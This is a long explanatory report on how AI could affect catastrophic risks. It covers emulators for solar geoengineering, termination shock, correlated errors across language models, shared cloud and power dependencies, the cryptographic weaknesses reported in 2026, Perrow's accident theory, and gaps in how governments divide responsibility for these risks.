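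A conventional climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates the physics in each one step by step. Even HadCM3, an older model that is far faster than many newer ones, needs about 15 hours on a single ordinary processor to simulate one year. An emulator is an AI model trained on data from a slower model, or from the real atmosphere, to imitate it. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026), an emulator called ACE2 runs about 130 times faster than the physics-based model it imitates and uses about 700 times less energy. At that speed, researchers could test hundreds of possible cooling programmes instead of a handful.

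A team from Edinburgh and Imperial College London proposes doing this by adapting NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning (*AI for Safe Climate Cooling*, Roesch, Bommer and colleagues, 2026). The team would also use tools that help experts see how the model reaches its results, so that they can spot physics it has learned incorrectly. The paper is a conference abstract and gives no results.

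The main difficulty is that geoengineering would create conditions missing from the historical record. Clouds respond both to temperature and directly to carbon dioxide. Because the two have risen together, a model trained only on historical data can't easily separate their effects. Beucler and colleagues point out that such a model could fail under geoengineering, when carbon dioxide stays high but temperature doesn't.

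Suppose, as an invented example, that each degree of warming raises a region's rainfall by 3%, while the carbon dioxide that accompanies it lowers rainfall by 2%. The records would show only the net effect, a rise of 1% per degree. If particles then cancelled 2°C of warming but the carbon dioxide stayed, rainfall would be 4% lower than before the warming, but a model that had learned the 1% rule would predict no change.

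AI climate models have already disagreed widely in tests outside the historical range. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models, which reproduced the climate since 1979 about as well as a conventional model, though some underestimated the warming trend. When the researchers warmed the oceans by 2°C or 4°C, the models' predictions diverged. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, 2026) also tested 4°C of ocean warming. Land warmed by 3.8°C in a physics-based model and 3.9°C in NeuralGCM, but by only 1.8°C in LUCIE, an emulator that learned entirely from data. Someone who relied on LUCIE would conclude that the land needed less than half as much cooling as the other two models imply.

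Giving a model carbon dioxide levels as an input doesn't fully solve the problem. Henn and colleagues excluded them because they rise so steadily that a model can infer the date from them and memorise when events such as El Niños happened. But *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) notes that a version of ACE2 without this input failed to learn the historical warming trend properly, while an earlier version with it succeeded. A model without the input also has no direct way to represent conditions in which carbon dioxide and temperature no longer change together.

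Better training data should help. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduced a collection of 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models, the first machine-learning dataset to include stratospheric injection. In *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026), an emulator made smaller errors when researchers chose scenarios specifically for training it instead of using the standard ones. However, these methods can only make an emulator match a physics-based model more closely, and that model may itself be wrong about the Earth. *Investigating Inductive Biases for Machine Learning Emulation of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2026) found that even emulators with low forecast error could misrepresent the waves that drive major disturbances high in the atmosphere, where the injected particles would be.

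An emulator that missed a loss of rainfall could lead a government to approve a harmful programme. Researchers can reduce that risk by using emulators to narrow the options and then running the best candidates through several physics-based models. This would catch errors specific to the emulator but not errors that all the models share.

### Choosing and adjusting the cooling

In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019), Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggested using AI to decide how much aerosol to inject at each latitude. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions, receives a score for each result and gradually favours actions that score well. Each year, their software would choose one of ten amounts for each of 73 latitude bands, giving 10⁷³ possible combinations. Its score would depend on the region whose temperature and rainfall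 changed most, so it couldn't offset a disrupted monsoon in one region with better weather elsewhere. They planned to train the software on an emulator and check its strategies in a full climate model, but they did not report a trained system. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, a survey from the same year, labelled this use of AI to control geoengineering "long-term" and its impact uncertain.

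In *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) trained software to manage solar geoengineering in a simplified climate model. They doubled carbon dioxide and let the software set the particle concentration in seven bands of latitude each month to keep temperature and the balance of rain and evaporation close to present levels. After 34 practice runs of 30 simulated years each, the software's total error had fallen from 400 to 99. The best programme with a constant, even layer of particles had an error of 124.

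The software used a different strategy when cooling began after several years of warming. It started with almost 50% more particles than it needed in the long run, then cut back over about ten years. This makes physical sense because the ocean has already stored heat, and a large early dose removes it faster. But it would be dangerous in practice, because a government that started late would have a reason to act on a large scale before testing the technology. Quan and colleagues also warn that such strategies may be unstable and hard to understand. They did not compare their software with the simpler control methods already used in geoengineering research, so it is unclear whether AI would do better.

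In a simulation by Dubey and colleagues, a computer chose how much to cool five bands of ocean, updating its choice every eight days. The results depended heavily on its goal. When the goal was to restore the average land temperature, it removed 93% of the warming but concentrated the cooling on the equator, which became too dry. When the goal was to restore the pattern of temperature across the land, it removed 92% of the warming and also brought rainfall close to normal. An official who compared the two strategies only on average temperature would therefore have chosen the one that dried out the equator.

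The best strategy also depended on the model. Its strongest cooling was at 45° north in two of the three models, but in the subtropics in LUCIE. A strategy from the physics-based model cut the squared error in land temperature 25-fold in that model and 22-fold in NeuralGCM, but only about twofold in LUCIE. Dubey and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of a method, not a deployable strategy. Their simulations cooled the sea surface directly and did not include particles.

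### Monitoring a programme

Satellites could detect a large layer of particles fairly quickly, but measuring its effect on the climate takes much longer. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) describes earlier work in which a simple machine-learning model could tell whether a simulated programme was running, and made no mistakes from about the fifth year. Another team could tell within about two years at which of seven latitudes a single country had injected particles.

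Petchetti and Visioni tested software on a harder task: telling apart five simulated programmes that all aimed for the same global temperature but released particles at different latitudes. The software needed 8 to 14 years of simulated cooling before it could reliably identify the programme, and at its best it was right 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Such software might need longer in the real world, because theirs was trained and tested on data from the same climate model.

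Natural variation can hide the effects of a programme in a single region for years or decades. A run of hot summers could make a programme look like a failure when it is working as designed. If software wrongly attributed those summers to too few particles, and officials followed its recommendation to add more, the programme could cause too much cooling later. The opposite error, treating real damage as natural variation, could let a harmful programme continue for years.

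### Blame for a drought or flood

Suppose one country runs a cooling programme and its neighbour then has a severe drought. To judge whether the programme is to blame, scientists would compare the chance of such a drought with the programme and without it.

| Chance of such a drought in any year | Neighbour's model | Cooling country's model |
|---|---|---|
| Before global warming | 5% | 5% |
| With greenhouse gases and the programme | 12% | 12% |
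| With the same greenhouse gases but no programme | 8% | 15% |

The neighbour would conclude that the programme had made the drought 50% more likely, while the cooling country would conclude that it had made the drought 20% less likely. The two models give the same results for the past and present, which scientists can check against weather records, and differ only about a world without the programme, which nobody can observe. More years of data would help only indirectly, for example by showing which model better predicts rainfall after a volcanic eruption.

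This much disagreement is plausible even without AI. *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) found that differences between detailed physics-based models in their simulations of today's regional climates were often larger than the changes simulated over 30 years of warming. AI could make the dispute harder to settle, because each government could cheaply produce its own model and outsiders might struggle to see why the results differed. Shared, open models could make it easier to settle if both governments agreed to use them before anything went wrong.

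Governments may also make accusations without good evidence. In 2018 an Iranian general accused Israel of stealing Iran's clouds, and the head of forecasting at Iran's weather service replied that this was impossible. Nothing serious followed, but Israel had no programme to cool the planet. Tang and Kemp think disputes over a real programme could add to existing tensions and might lead some countries to develop ways of counteracting the cooling. They think it is impossible to predict whether such disputes would lead to war.

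### The double catastrophe

In 2013, Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe", in which a nuclear war, pandemic or other disaster causes society to collapse while a cooling programme is masking a large amount of warming. Nobody can keep the programme's flights going, so the warming returns within years and hits people who have already lost much of their food supply, medicine and government. Baum and his colleagues thought the worst plausible outcomes included human extinction. They argued that the decision to begin such a programme should depend on whether a double catastrophe or climate change alone is more likely to cause a global catastrophe.

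Tang and Kemp extended this argument by examining four ways stratospheric injection could contribute to global catastrophic risk. The first is direct damage, for example to ecosystems or the ozone layer. They found no known mechanism that would make this catastrophic on its own, but didn't rule one out. The second is interaction with other hazards. They thought injection could plausibly help cause only a large war, but that termination shock could make almost any of the hazards worse. After a nuclear war, smoke could cool the planet sharply, and once it cleared, the loss of the injected particles would add to the warming. A severe solar storm could damage aircraft, satellites and power grids at once.

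The third way is through pressure on farming, health and international politics, though these effects look modest but uncertain. The fourth and most important is latent risk. A cooling programme would make the likely outcomes of climate change milder but the unlikely ones much worse, because the warming it had hidden would start to do harm if another disaster stopped its flights.

The longer a programme runs, the more likely it is that a disaster will interrupt it. Tang and Kemp cite a model that puts the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance over a fifty-year programme would be

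1 − 0.991⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

This is only one model's estimate, and estimates of the chance of a major solar storm over roughly a decade range from 0.46% to 20.3%.

Critics think the danger of termination shock is exaggerated. They argue that governments would have strong reasons to resume the flights and several months to do it, and that the cost would be small even for a badly damaged economy. A programme might also hide too little warming to cause a shock, since one estimate puts the threshold at about 0.3°C. Tang and Kemp reply that governments often fail to do what is obviously worthwhile. For example, three billion more doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have brought benefits worth an estimated $17.4 trillion for at most $120 billion, yet production stayed too low. Tang and Kemp also expect governments to turn to geoengineering mainly in an emergency, when there would be a lot of warming to hide.

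Both sides agree that a programme that masks little warming poses little danger of this kind. Tang and Kemp recommend keeping any programme small and not relying on it alone. They describe the evidence on nearly every pathway as limited, and found no study that modelled nuclear winter and termination shock together. Their case that a large programme would be dangerous after a global catastrophe is strong, because it depends only on well-understood physics and a long interruption. It is less clear how likely governments are to build one.

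### Whether reliance on AI would change these arguments

Tang and Kemp discuss AI only briefly. They note that reinforcement learning might one day be used to manage the particles, but that people might not understand its decisions and it might generalise badly from incomplete data. They also warn that hackers could attack the software. Nobody has studied a cooling programme that depends on AI, so anything beyond this is inference.

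AI would probably make short interruptions more likely. It needs power and data networks, so a cyberattack or a faulty update could halt a programme even if its aircraft still worked. Operators could usually fix such a fault within the months available. A disaster large enough to keep the computers off for years would probably ground the aircraft too, so AI might add little to the double catastrophe.

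AI could add more risk if people forgot how to run the programme without it. Staff who had followed the software's instructions for twenty years might struggle to restart the flights by themselves after a disaster. A simple written schedule would be a sensible backup. In simulations by Dubey and colleagues, a fixed pattern of cooling worked about as well as one that the computer kept adjusting, though a real climate would be less predictable.

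AI might affect latent risk most by making the programme larger. If software seemed to control the side effects well, governments might become willing to mask two degrees of warming instead of half a degree. An interruption would then do much more harm, even if the software never made a mistake. AI could also make a war more likely by worsening a dispute over a drought, and the war could then stop the flights. Each of these steps is plausible, but there is no evidence of how likely the whole chain is.

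### Comparing the risks with those of warming

AI could also reduce the danger. Tang and Kemp complain that researchers mostly simulate well-run programmes, and fast emulators would make it easier to examine bad ones, such as several countries releasing particles without coordination. Governments could then learn of any alarming results before anyone began. Fast models might also help after a large volcanic eruption, when operators might have to cut injections in one hemisphere within weeks and increase them in the other. These benefits depend on the models being reliable in conditions they were not trained on.

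Rejecting solar geoengineering would also leave people exposed to the risks of warming. *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification* (Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk, 2025) compares it with cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate. Each option reduces some risks and adds others. Solar geoengineering could prevent heat deaths and perhaps help avoid tipping points, but it could slow the ozone layer's recovery, cause acid rain and lead to conflict. Replacing coal with nuclear or hydroelectric power brings different dangers, and air conditioning protects people from heat but may increase emissions.

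A common objection is that the prospect of geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Wiener and colleagues report mixed evidence for this, with many studies finding no effect or even the opposite. They also argue that a new risk is not by itself a reason to reject a policy, because it may be small compared with the risk the policy removes. They list the risks without measuring them, so their comparison doesn't show whether geoengineering would be worthwhile. The comparison does suggest that other methods may have different weaknesses. For example, spraying sea salt to brighten clouds over a single region might carry less danger of termination shock, but it could change rainfall in neighbouring countries.

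### Rules and companies

No international body has clear authority over solar geoengineering. Wiener and colleagues describe a patchwork of treaties that each cover part of it. The Paris Agreement sets a temperature goal but has no rules on reflecting sunlight. The ozone treaties might apply if particles damaged the ozone layer. Another treaty restricts hostile changes to the environment, but a government would surely deny that its purpose was hostile. Some governments have acted on their own. Mexico announced a ban in 2023, after the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons there carrying sulphur dioxide, and Tennessee and Florida have since passed bans.

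Wiener and colleagues recommend regular international assessments and an open international monitoring system, which they think both supporters and opponents of geoengineering could accept. Either could help with the disagreement over the drought. If governments agreed in advance on data, models and tests, they would have less room afterwards to choose a model that suited them. Neither measure would determine who may start a programme or who must pay for damage.

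Companies are developing the technology before these rules exist. In April 2026, staff at Stardust, an Israel-based company that raised $60 million from investors in 2025, published *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements that SRM systems should meet* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026). They call for particles that are safe for people and the environment, a gradual start and finish, and measurements detailed enough to adjust the cooling every month over areas about 1,000 kilometres across. They accept that governments must set the rules and that no system would be completely safe.

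The company has a commercial interest in the standards that governments adopt, and in its claim that reflecting sunlight may be the only way to limit warming in the coming decades. That doesn't make the requirements wrong. Monthly adjustment and a gradual finish would both be useful, though a gradual finish helps only if the operators can still fly. The document doesn't explain how anyone would verify that a system met the requirements. It also sets no requirements for crops, because studies commonly predict no significant change in global harvests. Tang and Kemp report that the effects vary by crop and region, and that groundnut yields in India might fall. Farmers there could be harmed even if the global harvest stayed the same.

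Others doubt that companies should lead this work. Reflective, an organisation that supports research on reflecting sunlight, lists a November 2025 article arguing that a for-profit race is bad for science and public trust. Private money can speed up research that governments have been slow to fund. But a company that hopes to sell cooling has reason to favour large, long-lasting programmes, which carry the greatest risk of termination shock.

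## Shared AI models, networks and power supplies

A nuclear early-warning centre, a vaccine laboratory and a programme to cool the climate would have little reason to communicate with one another, but all three need electricity, computers and secure messaging, and they might well use the same few AI models. If one of these shared systems failed, protection against several dangers could weaken at the same time.

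A fault in ordinary software has already disrupted many services at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centres lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and Delta Air Lines needed about five days to recover.

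### How often language models make the same mistake

A military analyst, a health agency and a grid operator could each use a different AI model to avoid sharing one model's faults, but this works only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. It looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. On one set of four-option questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

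Models overlapped more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and also that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Kim and colleagues showed the practical effect by simulating 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of job applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants were turned down by every employer, compared with the 0.3% expected if the models' choices had been independent.

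Newer studies found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used cases with no single correct answer. The sixteen models' answers varied about as much as those of 1.7 independent voices, not much more than the 1.4 from asking one model repeatedly.

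Testing models in pairs can also hide how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions.

| Question | Models that fail in the first case | Models that fail in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

In both cases, each model fails on two questions and each pair fails together on one. But the three models never all fail together in the first case, while in the second they do on a quarter of the questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise failure rates don't generally determine how often all the models fail together. Chen also tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from the pairs had predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems,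 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured overlap in forecasts, which are closer to what a government analyst does. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the figure for people at between 0.1 and 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

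n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more models barely helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. The three models are now old, and nobody has published the same test on their successors.

### Whether a second model is a useful check

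Some of this overlap may arise because models fail on the same hard questions, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they allowed for difficulty, the overlap almost vanished in one of the datasets that Kim and colleagues had used. In the other, some overlap remained, and it seemed to be related to the models' developer or family. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so he was partly revising his own result.

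Jo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the correction. They estimated each question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models shared a blind spot, they would count the questions it affected as hard, and the blind spot would not show up in the results.

For someone who uses one model to check another, it matters less why both are wrong than how often. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to 10% of four-option questions, and an equally accurate second model checks it. An error goes unnoticed when the second model gives the same wrong answer. If the two were independent, this would happen on

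10% × 10% × 1/3 ≈ 0.3%

of questions. Now suppose that the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and that they then agree 60% of the time, as in the first dataset from Kim and colleagues. The figure becomes

10% × 50% × 60% = 3%

or nine times as many. The second model still catches seven errors out of ten, so it is a weaker check than it appears but far from useless.

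An experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) supports this. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that an AI model had written. Two separate reviews by that model found 43% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 57%. Part of the gain may have come from the second model being a better reviewer, because using both models did not clearly beat two reviews by the second model alone.

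The choice of a better check depends on what causes the overlap. If models share a blind spot because they learned from the same text, an experienced person may notice the mistake. If the question is hard for everyone, the person may fail too, and only new information will help. That information can come from a separate instrument, such as the radars that back up warning satellites, or from a person telephoning someone at the scene, but a second model usually reads the same data as the first. People aren't fully independent of the models either. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors followed a similar pattern across subjects before ChatGPT existed, though the comparison covered only five subjects.

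These studies used exam questions, forecasts and planted errors, not decisions in a control room. Shared mistakes would also matter less if the analyst, the health agency and the grid operator asked unrelated questions, but they become dangerous when one event leads all three to ask the same one. After a severe storm, for example, all three might ask how long the power will be out. If their models all gave estimates that were too short, hospitals that the military was relying on could run out of generator fuel.

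### Data centres, electricity and chips

Most organisations run large AI models in data centres that belong to a few cloud companies. These are physical buildings with addresses, as Kahn (2026) observed in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. On 1 March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*).

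According to EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs*, the outages affected Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, two payment apps and the ride-hailing service Careem. Food delivery and business software also stopped working for some customers. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. In a company update quoted by Fintech News, Amazon said it expected a long recovery, partly because water used to fight the fires had caused further damage.

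Amazon divides each region into "availability zones" with separate buildings and power supplies, so that a fire or a broken transformer in one leaves the others running. The strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline. Zones in one small country protect well against accidents, but a war can reach all of them. A bank could keep a copy of its systems on another continent, but that costs more, and many countries restrict where banks may store customers' data.

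The reported interruptions were expensive and inconvenient, but far from a global catastrophe. They show that a regional war can interrupt civilian services that share computers with the armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists adds that when military and civilian users compete for limited computing power in a crisis, it isn't always clear who would get priority. A health ministry that planned to use AI against an outbreak could have to wait until the military had the computing power it needed.

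Electricity is an older and probably deeper dependency. In February 2021 a cold spell in Texas froze gas wells and pipelines, which left power stations short of fuel. The grid operator cut off customers to prevent a collapse, but some of them were gas facilities, so even less fuel reached the power stations. More than 200 people died. The operator later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a total collapse that could have lasted weeks. Relying on AI to balance a grid would create a similar loop, because the AI runs in a data centre that needs power. Backup generators break the loop for as long as their fuel lasts, typically a day or two.

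Communications networks are part of the same loop, since people can't use a working AI system if the network connecting them to it fails. A chip shortage would take effect more slowly. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. If a war stopped production, existing data centres would keep working, but their owners would struggle to replace worn-out equipment or add capacity during a long emergency.

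### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Cryptography keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a payment or a software update comes from the right sender. It relies on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a key. Because most of the world's devices use the same few methods, a weakness in the mathematics could affect a bank, a hospital and a power company that share no suppliers.

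On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies (ONCD, NSA and CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They judged that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, separately urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", and that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. The statements may be compatible, since a weakness can be serious without yet being easy to exploit.

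Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST approved to resist future quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They also brought forward the deadline for replacing their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

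Outsiders still don't know which methods are weak, how much computing an attack would need, or whether anyone else has made the same discovery. Before the companies' statement, experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The statement doesn't contradict them, because a weakness can make encryption easier to break without breaking it. Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used the findings. But two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third group could too.

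The episode is also partly reassuring, because the companies told the government before any known attack and replacements for the old methods already existed. But switching to them everywhere will be slow. If two of the world's best-informed technology companies need until 2027, a small water company will probably need longer. Equipment in power stations and hospitals can stay in use for decades, and some of it is hard to update.

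The new quantum-resistant encryption standards could also become a shared weakness, because most of them rely on one family of mathematical problems, known as lattices. In 2025 NIST chose a backup that uses different mathematics in case someone finds a flaw. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that an organisation's readiness should be measured by how easily it can change methods, not by how much it trusts any one of them.

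A weakness could do harm in a crisis even if no one exploited it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that governments may act on the mere suspicion that an enemy has tampered with the AI systems they use for intelligence. Similarly, officers who no longer trusted their cryptography might lose minutes checking whether an order or a reassuring message was genuine, or might ignore it.

### Perrow's theory of accidents

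Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve opened to relieve pressure and then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent the signal to close it, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. Another instrument made it look as if the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was manageable alone, but together they led sensible operators to do the wrong thing.

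Perrow called a system's interactions complex when its parts affect one another in unplanned ways. He called a system tightly coupled when its steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little spare time or stock to absorb a mistake.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post office | Dam |
| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear power station |

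Perrow thought that serious accidents were inevitable, though not necessarily frequent, in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, and he included military early warning among them. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so there is time to fix a timetable that goes wrong. A dam is tightly coupled and can fail quickly, but engineers understand how. Perrow also thought that systems with both properties were hard to manage, because complex interactions call for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and an organisation can't easily have both.

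AI can make a system more dangerous because it is hard to understand and speeds events up. It can also make a system safer if engineers use it to spot hidden faults early or to give operators more time to respond.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley developed the opposing idea of high-reliability organisations, partly by studying aircraft carriers. In one often-told case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, then commended the sailor. Even junior crew can stop a landing, and authority shifts to whoever knows most about the problem. These practices suggest that Perrow's dilemma has at least a partial solution.

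Both theories are hard to test. If a system has run safely for thirty years, a supporter of Perrow can reply that its accident hasn't happened yet. Perrow also attributed several famous disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak, to more ordinary failings. Researchers on the other side chose organisations that were already safe, so their work can't show how many others tried the same practices and failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories using records of American nuclear weapons. He found a worrying series of near misses and sided more with Perrow.

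For shared AI systems, Perrow's view seems the safer guide to rare events. An aircraft carrier's crew practises landings every day and sees its mistakes at once, but nobody gets daily practice at handling the loss of the cloud, the grid and the telephone network together. The Berkeley findings are more useful for routine faults, which are common enough to learn from and can start a larger failure if nobody reports them.

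### Slack, diversity, manual fallback and redundancy

Perrow would simplify dangerous systems, make their parts less dependent on one another, and abandon a few of the systems, including nuclear weapons. The Berkeley researchers would keep them, invest in training and backup, and encourage staff to report small errors. In practice, the two approaches share several measures.

| Measure | Example | Main cost | When it fails |
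|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | A hospital stores a week of fuel and medicines | Money tied up in supplies that may expire | The emergency outlasts the supplies |
| Diversity | Two agencies choose AI models from different families | Extra training and maintenance, and perhaps a less accurate model | The models make the same mistakes anyway |
| Manual fallback | Grid staff regularly practise without AI | Staff time and slower work | Skills fade, or the task is too large for people |
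| Redundancy | A bank keeps a second system in another country | Up to twice the running cost | Both systems depend on the same faulty software |

The theories differ most on redundancy. The Berkeley researchers saw spare equipment and overlapping duties as a source of safety, but Perrow warned that every addition gives a system more parts that can interact. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, designers added metal plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 one broke loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. A simple, separate backup, such as a printed list of telephone numbers, avoids most of this problem.

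Organisations may lose the ability to work manually more easily than any other safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists points out that when staff lose skill by relying on AI, they depend on it even more. Regular practice can prevent this, but a manager under pressure to save money may drop it because a computer does the same work faster.

An invented example shows when diversity is worth its cost. Two agencies put the same questions to one AI model, which is wrong 5% of the time, so both are wrong together 5% of the time. The second agency then switches to a different model that is wrong 7% of the time. The models' errors overlap, and both agencies are now wrong together 3% of the time. The first is wrong alone 2% of the time and the second 4%. If an error by one agency alone costs 1 and an error by both together costs J, the switch pays when

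5 × J > 3 × J + 6

which means that J must be more than 3. For routine paperwork, two errors probably cost about twice as much as one, and both agencies should use the better model. In an emergency in which each agency is meant to catch the other's mistakes, a joint error could easily cost a hundred times as much, and the less accurate model is the better choice. But the second agency makes more mistakes of its own after switching, while both share the benefit, so it has little reason to switch unless someone is responsible for the two together.

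## Whether institutions built for one risk miss joint failures

Most governments handle catastrophic risks separately. A health ministry prepares for pandemics, a defence ministry runs the nuclear forces, and a newer office may test AI models. Officials in each could do their jobs correctly and still miss a failure that involves several of these institutions.

Something similar happened on a small scale in New York in 1999. Late that summer, doctors saw patients with an unusual brain infection, which federal health officials identified as St Louis encephalitis. At the same time, crows across the city and birds at the Bronx Zoo were dying. The zoo's pathologist, Tracey McNamara, doubted the diagnosis because St Louis encephalitis doesn't normally make birds ill, but she struggled to interest the public-health laboratories. About three weeks passed before scientists established that people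 and birds had the same disease, West Nile virus, which nobody had seen in the Americas before. Mosquitoes spread both diseases and the city was already spraying, so the mistake probably did little harm, but it could have mattered far more with a disease that needed a different response.

### Who is responsible for what

| Risk | Internationally | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
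| Nuclear war | UN Security Council; International Atomic Energy Agency for inspecting civilian nuclear material | The president decides on use, and the Pentagon runs the forces | The prime minister decides on use, and the Ministry of Defence runs the forces |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | WHO for outbreaks; Biological Weapons Convention for weapons | Health department for outbreaks; FBI for attacks | UK Health Security Agency for outbreaks; police and intelligence agencies for attacks |
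| Climate change | UN climate convention and Paris Agreement | Several agencies, with no single lead | Energy department for emissions; environment department for adaptation |
| Advanced AI | No worldwide body with binding powers | Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models; some states have their own laws | AI Security Institute tests models but can't block their release |

Responsibility for AI is the least settled, but the other areas have gaps too. Promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control are not treaties, the Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force, and no international body has clear authority over solar geoengineering.

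Both countries also have officials whose job is to coordinate. In Britain one ministry leads on each kind of emergency, and the Cabinet Office brings ministers together when an emergency involves several ministries. In the United States the National Security Council coordinates from the White House. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates disaster relief. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, the president or the homeland security secretary can also ask FEMA to coordinate the response to emergencies outside the main disaster-relief law. Someone therefore has the authority to deal with a joint crisis, but the right information may not reach that person in time.

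### An outbreak during a military crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries have put their forces on alert over a border dispute when people in one of them fall ill with an unknown disease. That country's government suspects its rival released the disease.

Doctors would notice an outbreak first. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on reporting health emergencies, give a government 48 hours to assess an urgent report. If the outbreak could become an international emergency, the government must then tell WHO within 24 hours. But a government that expects a war may not want to reveal that its soldiers are ill. WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency over the country's objections but can't send investigators without its consent.

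WHO also doesn't decide whether anyone has broken the ban on biological weapons. The accusing government could complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. It could also ask the UN secretary-general to send experts, who would need access to the site. Neither route works well in the first days of an outbreak, when nobody knows whether there was an attack.

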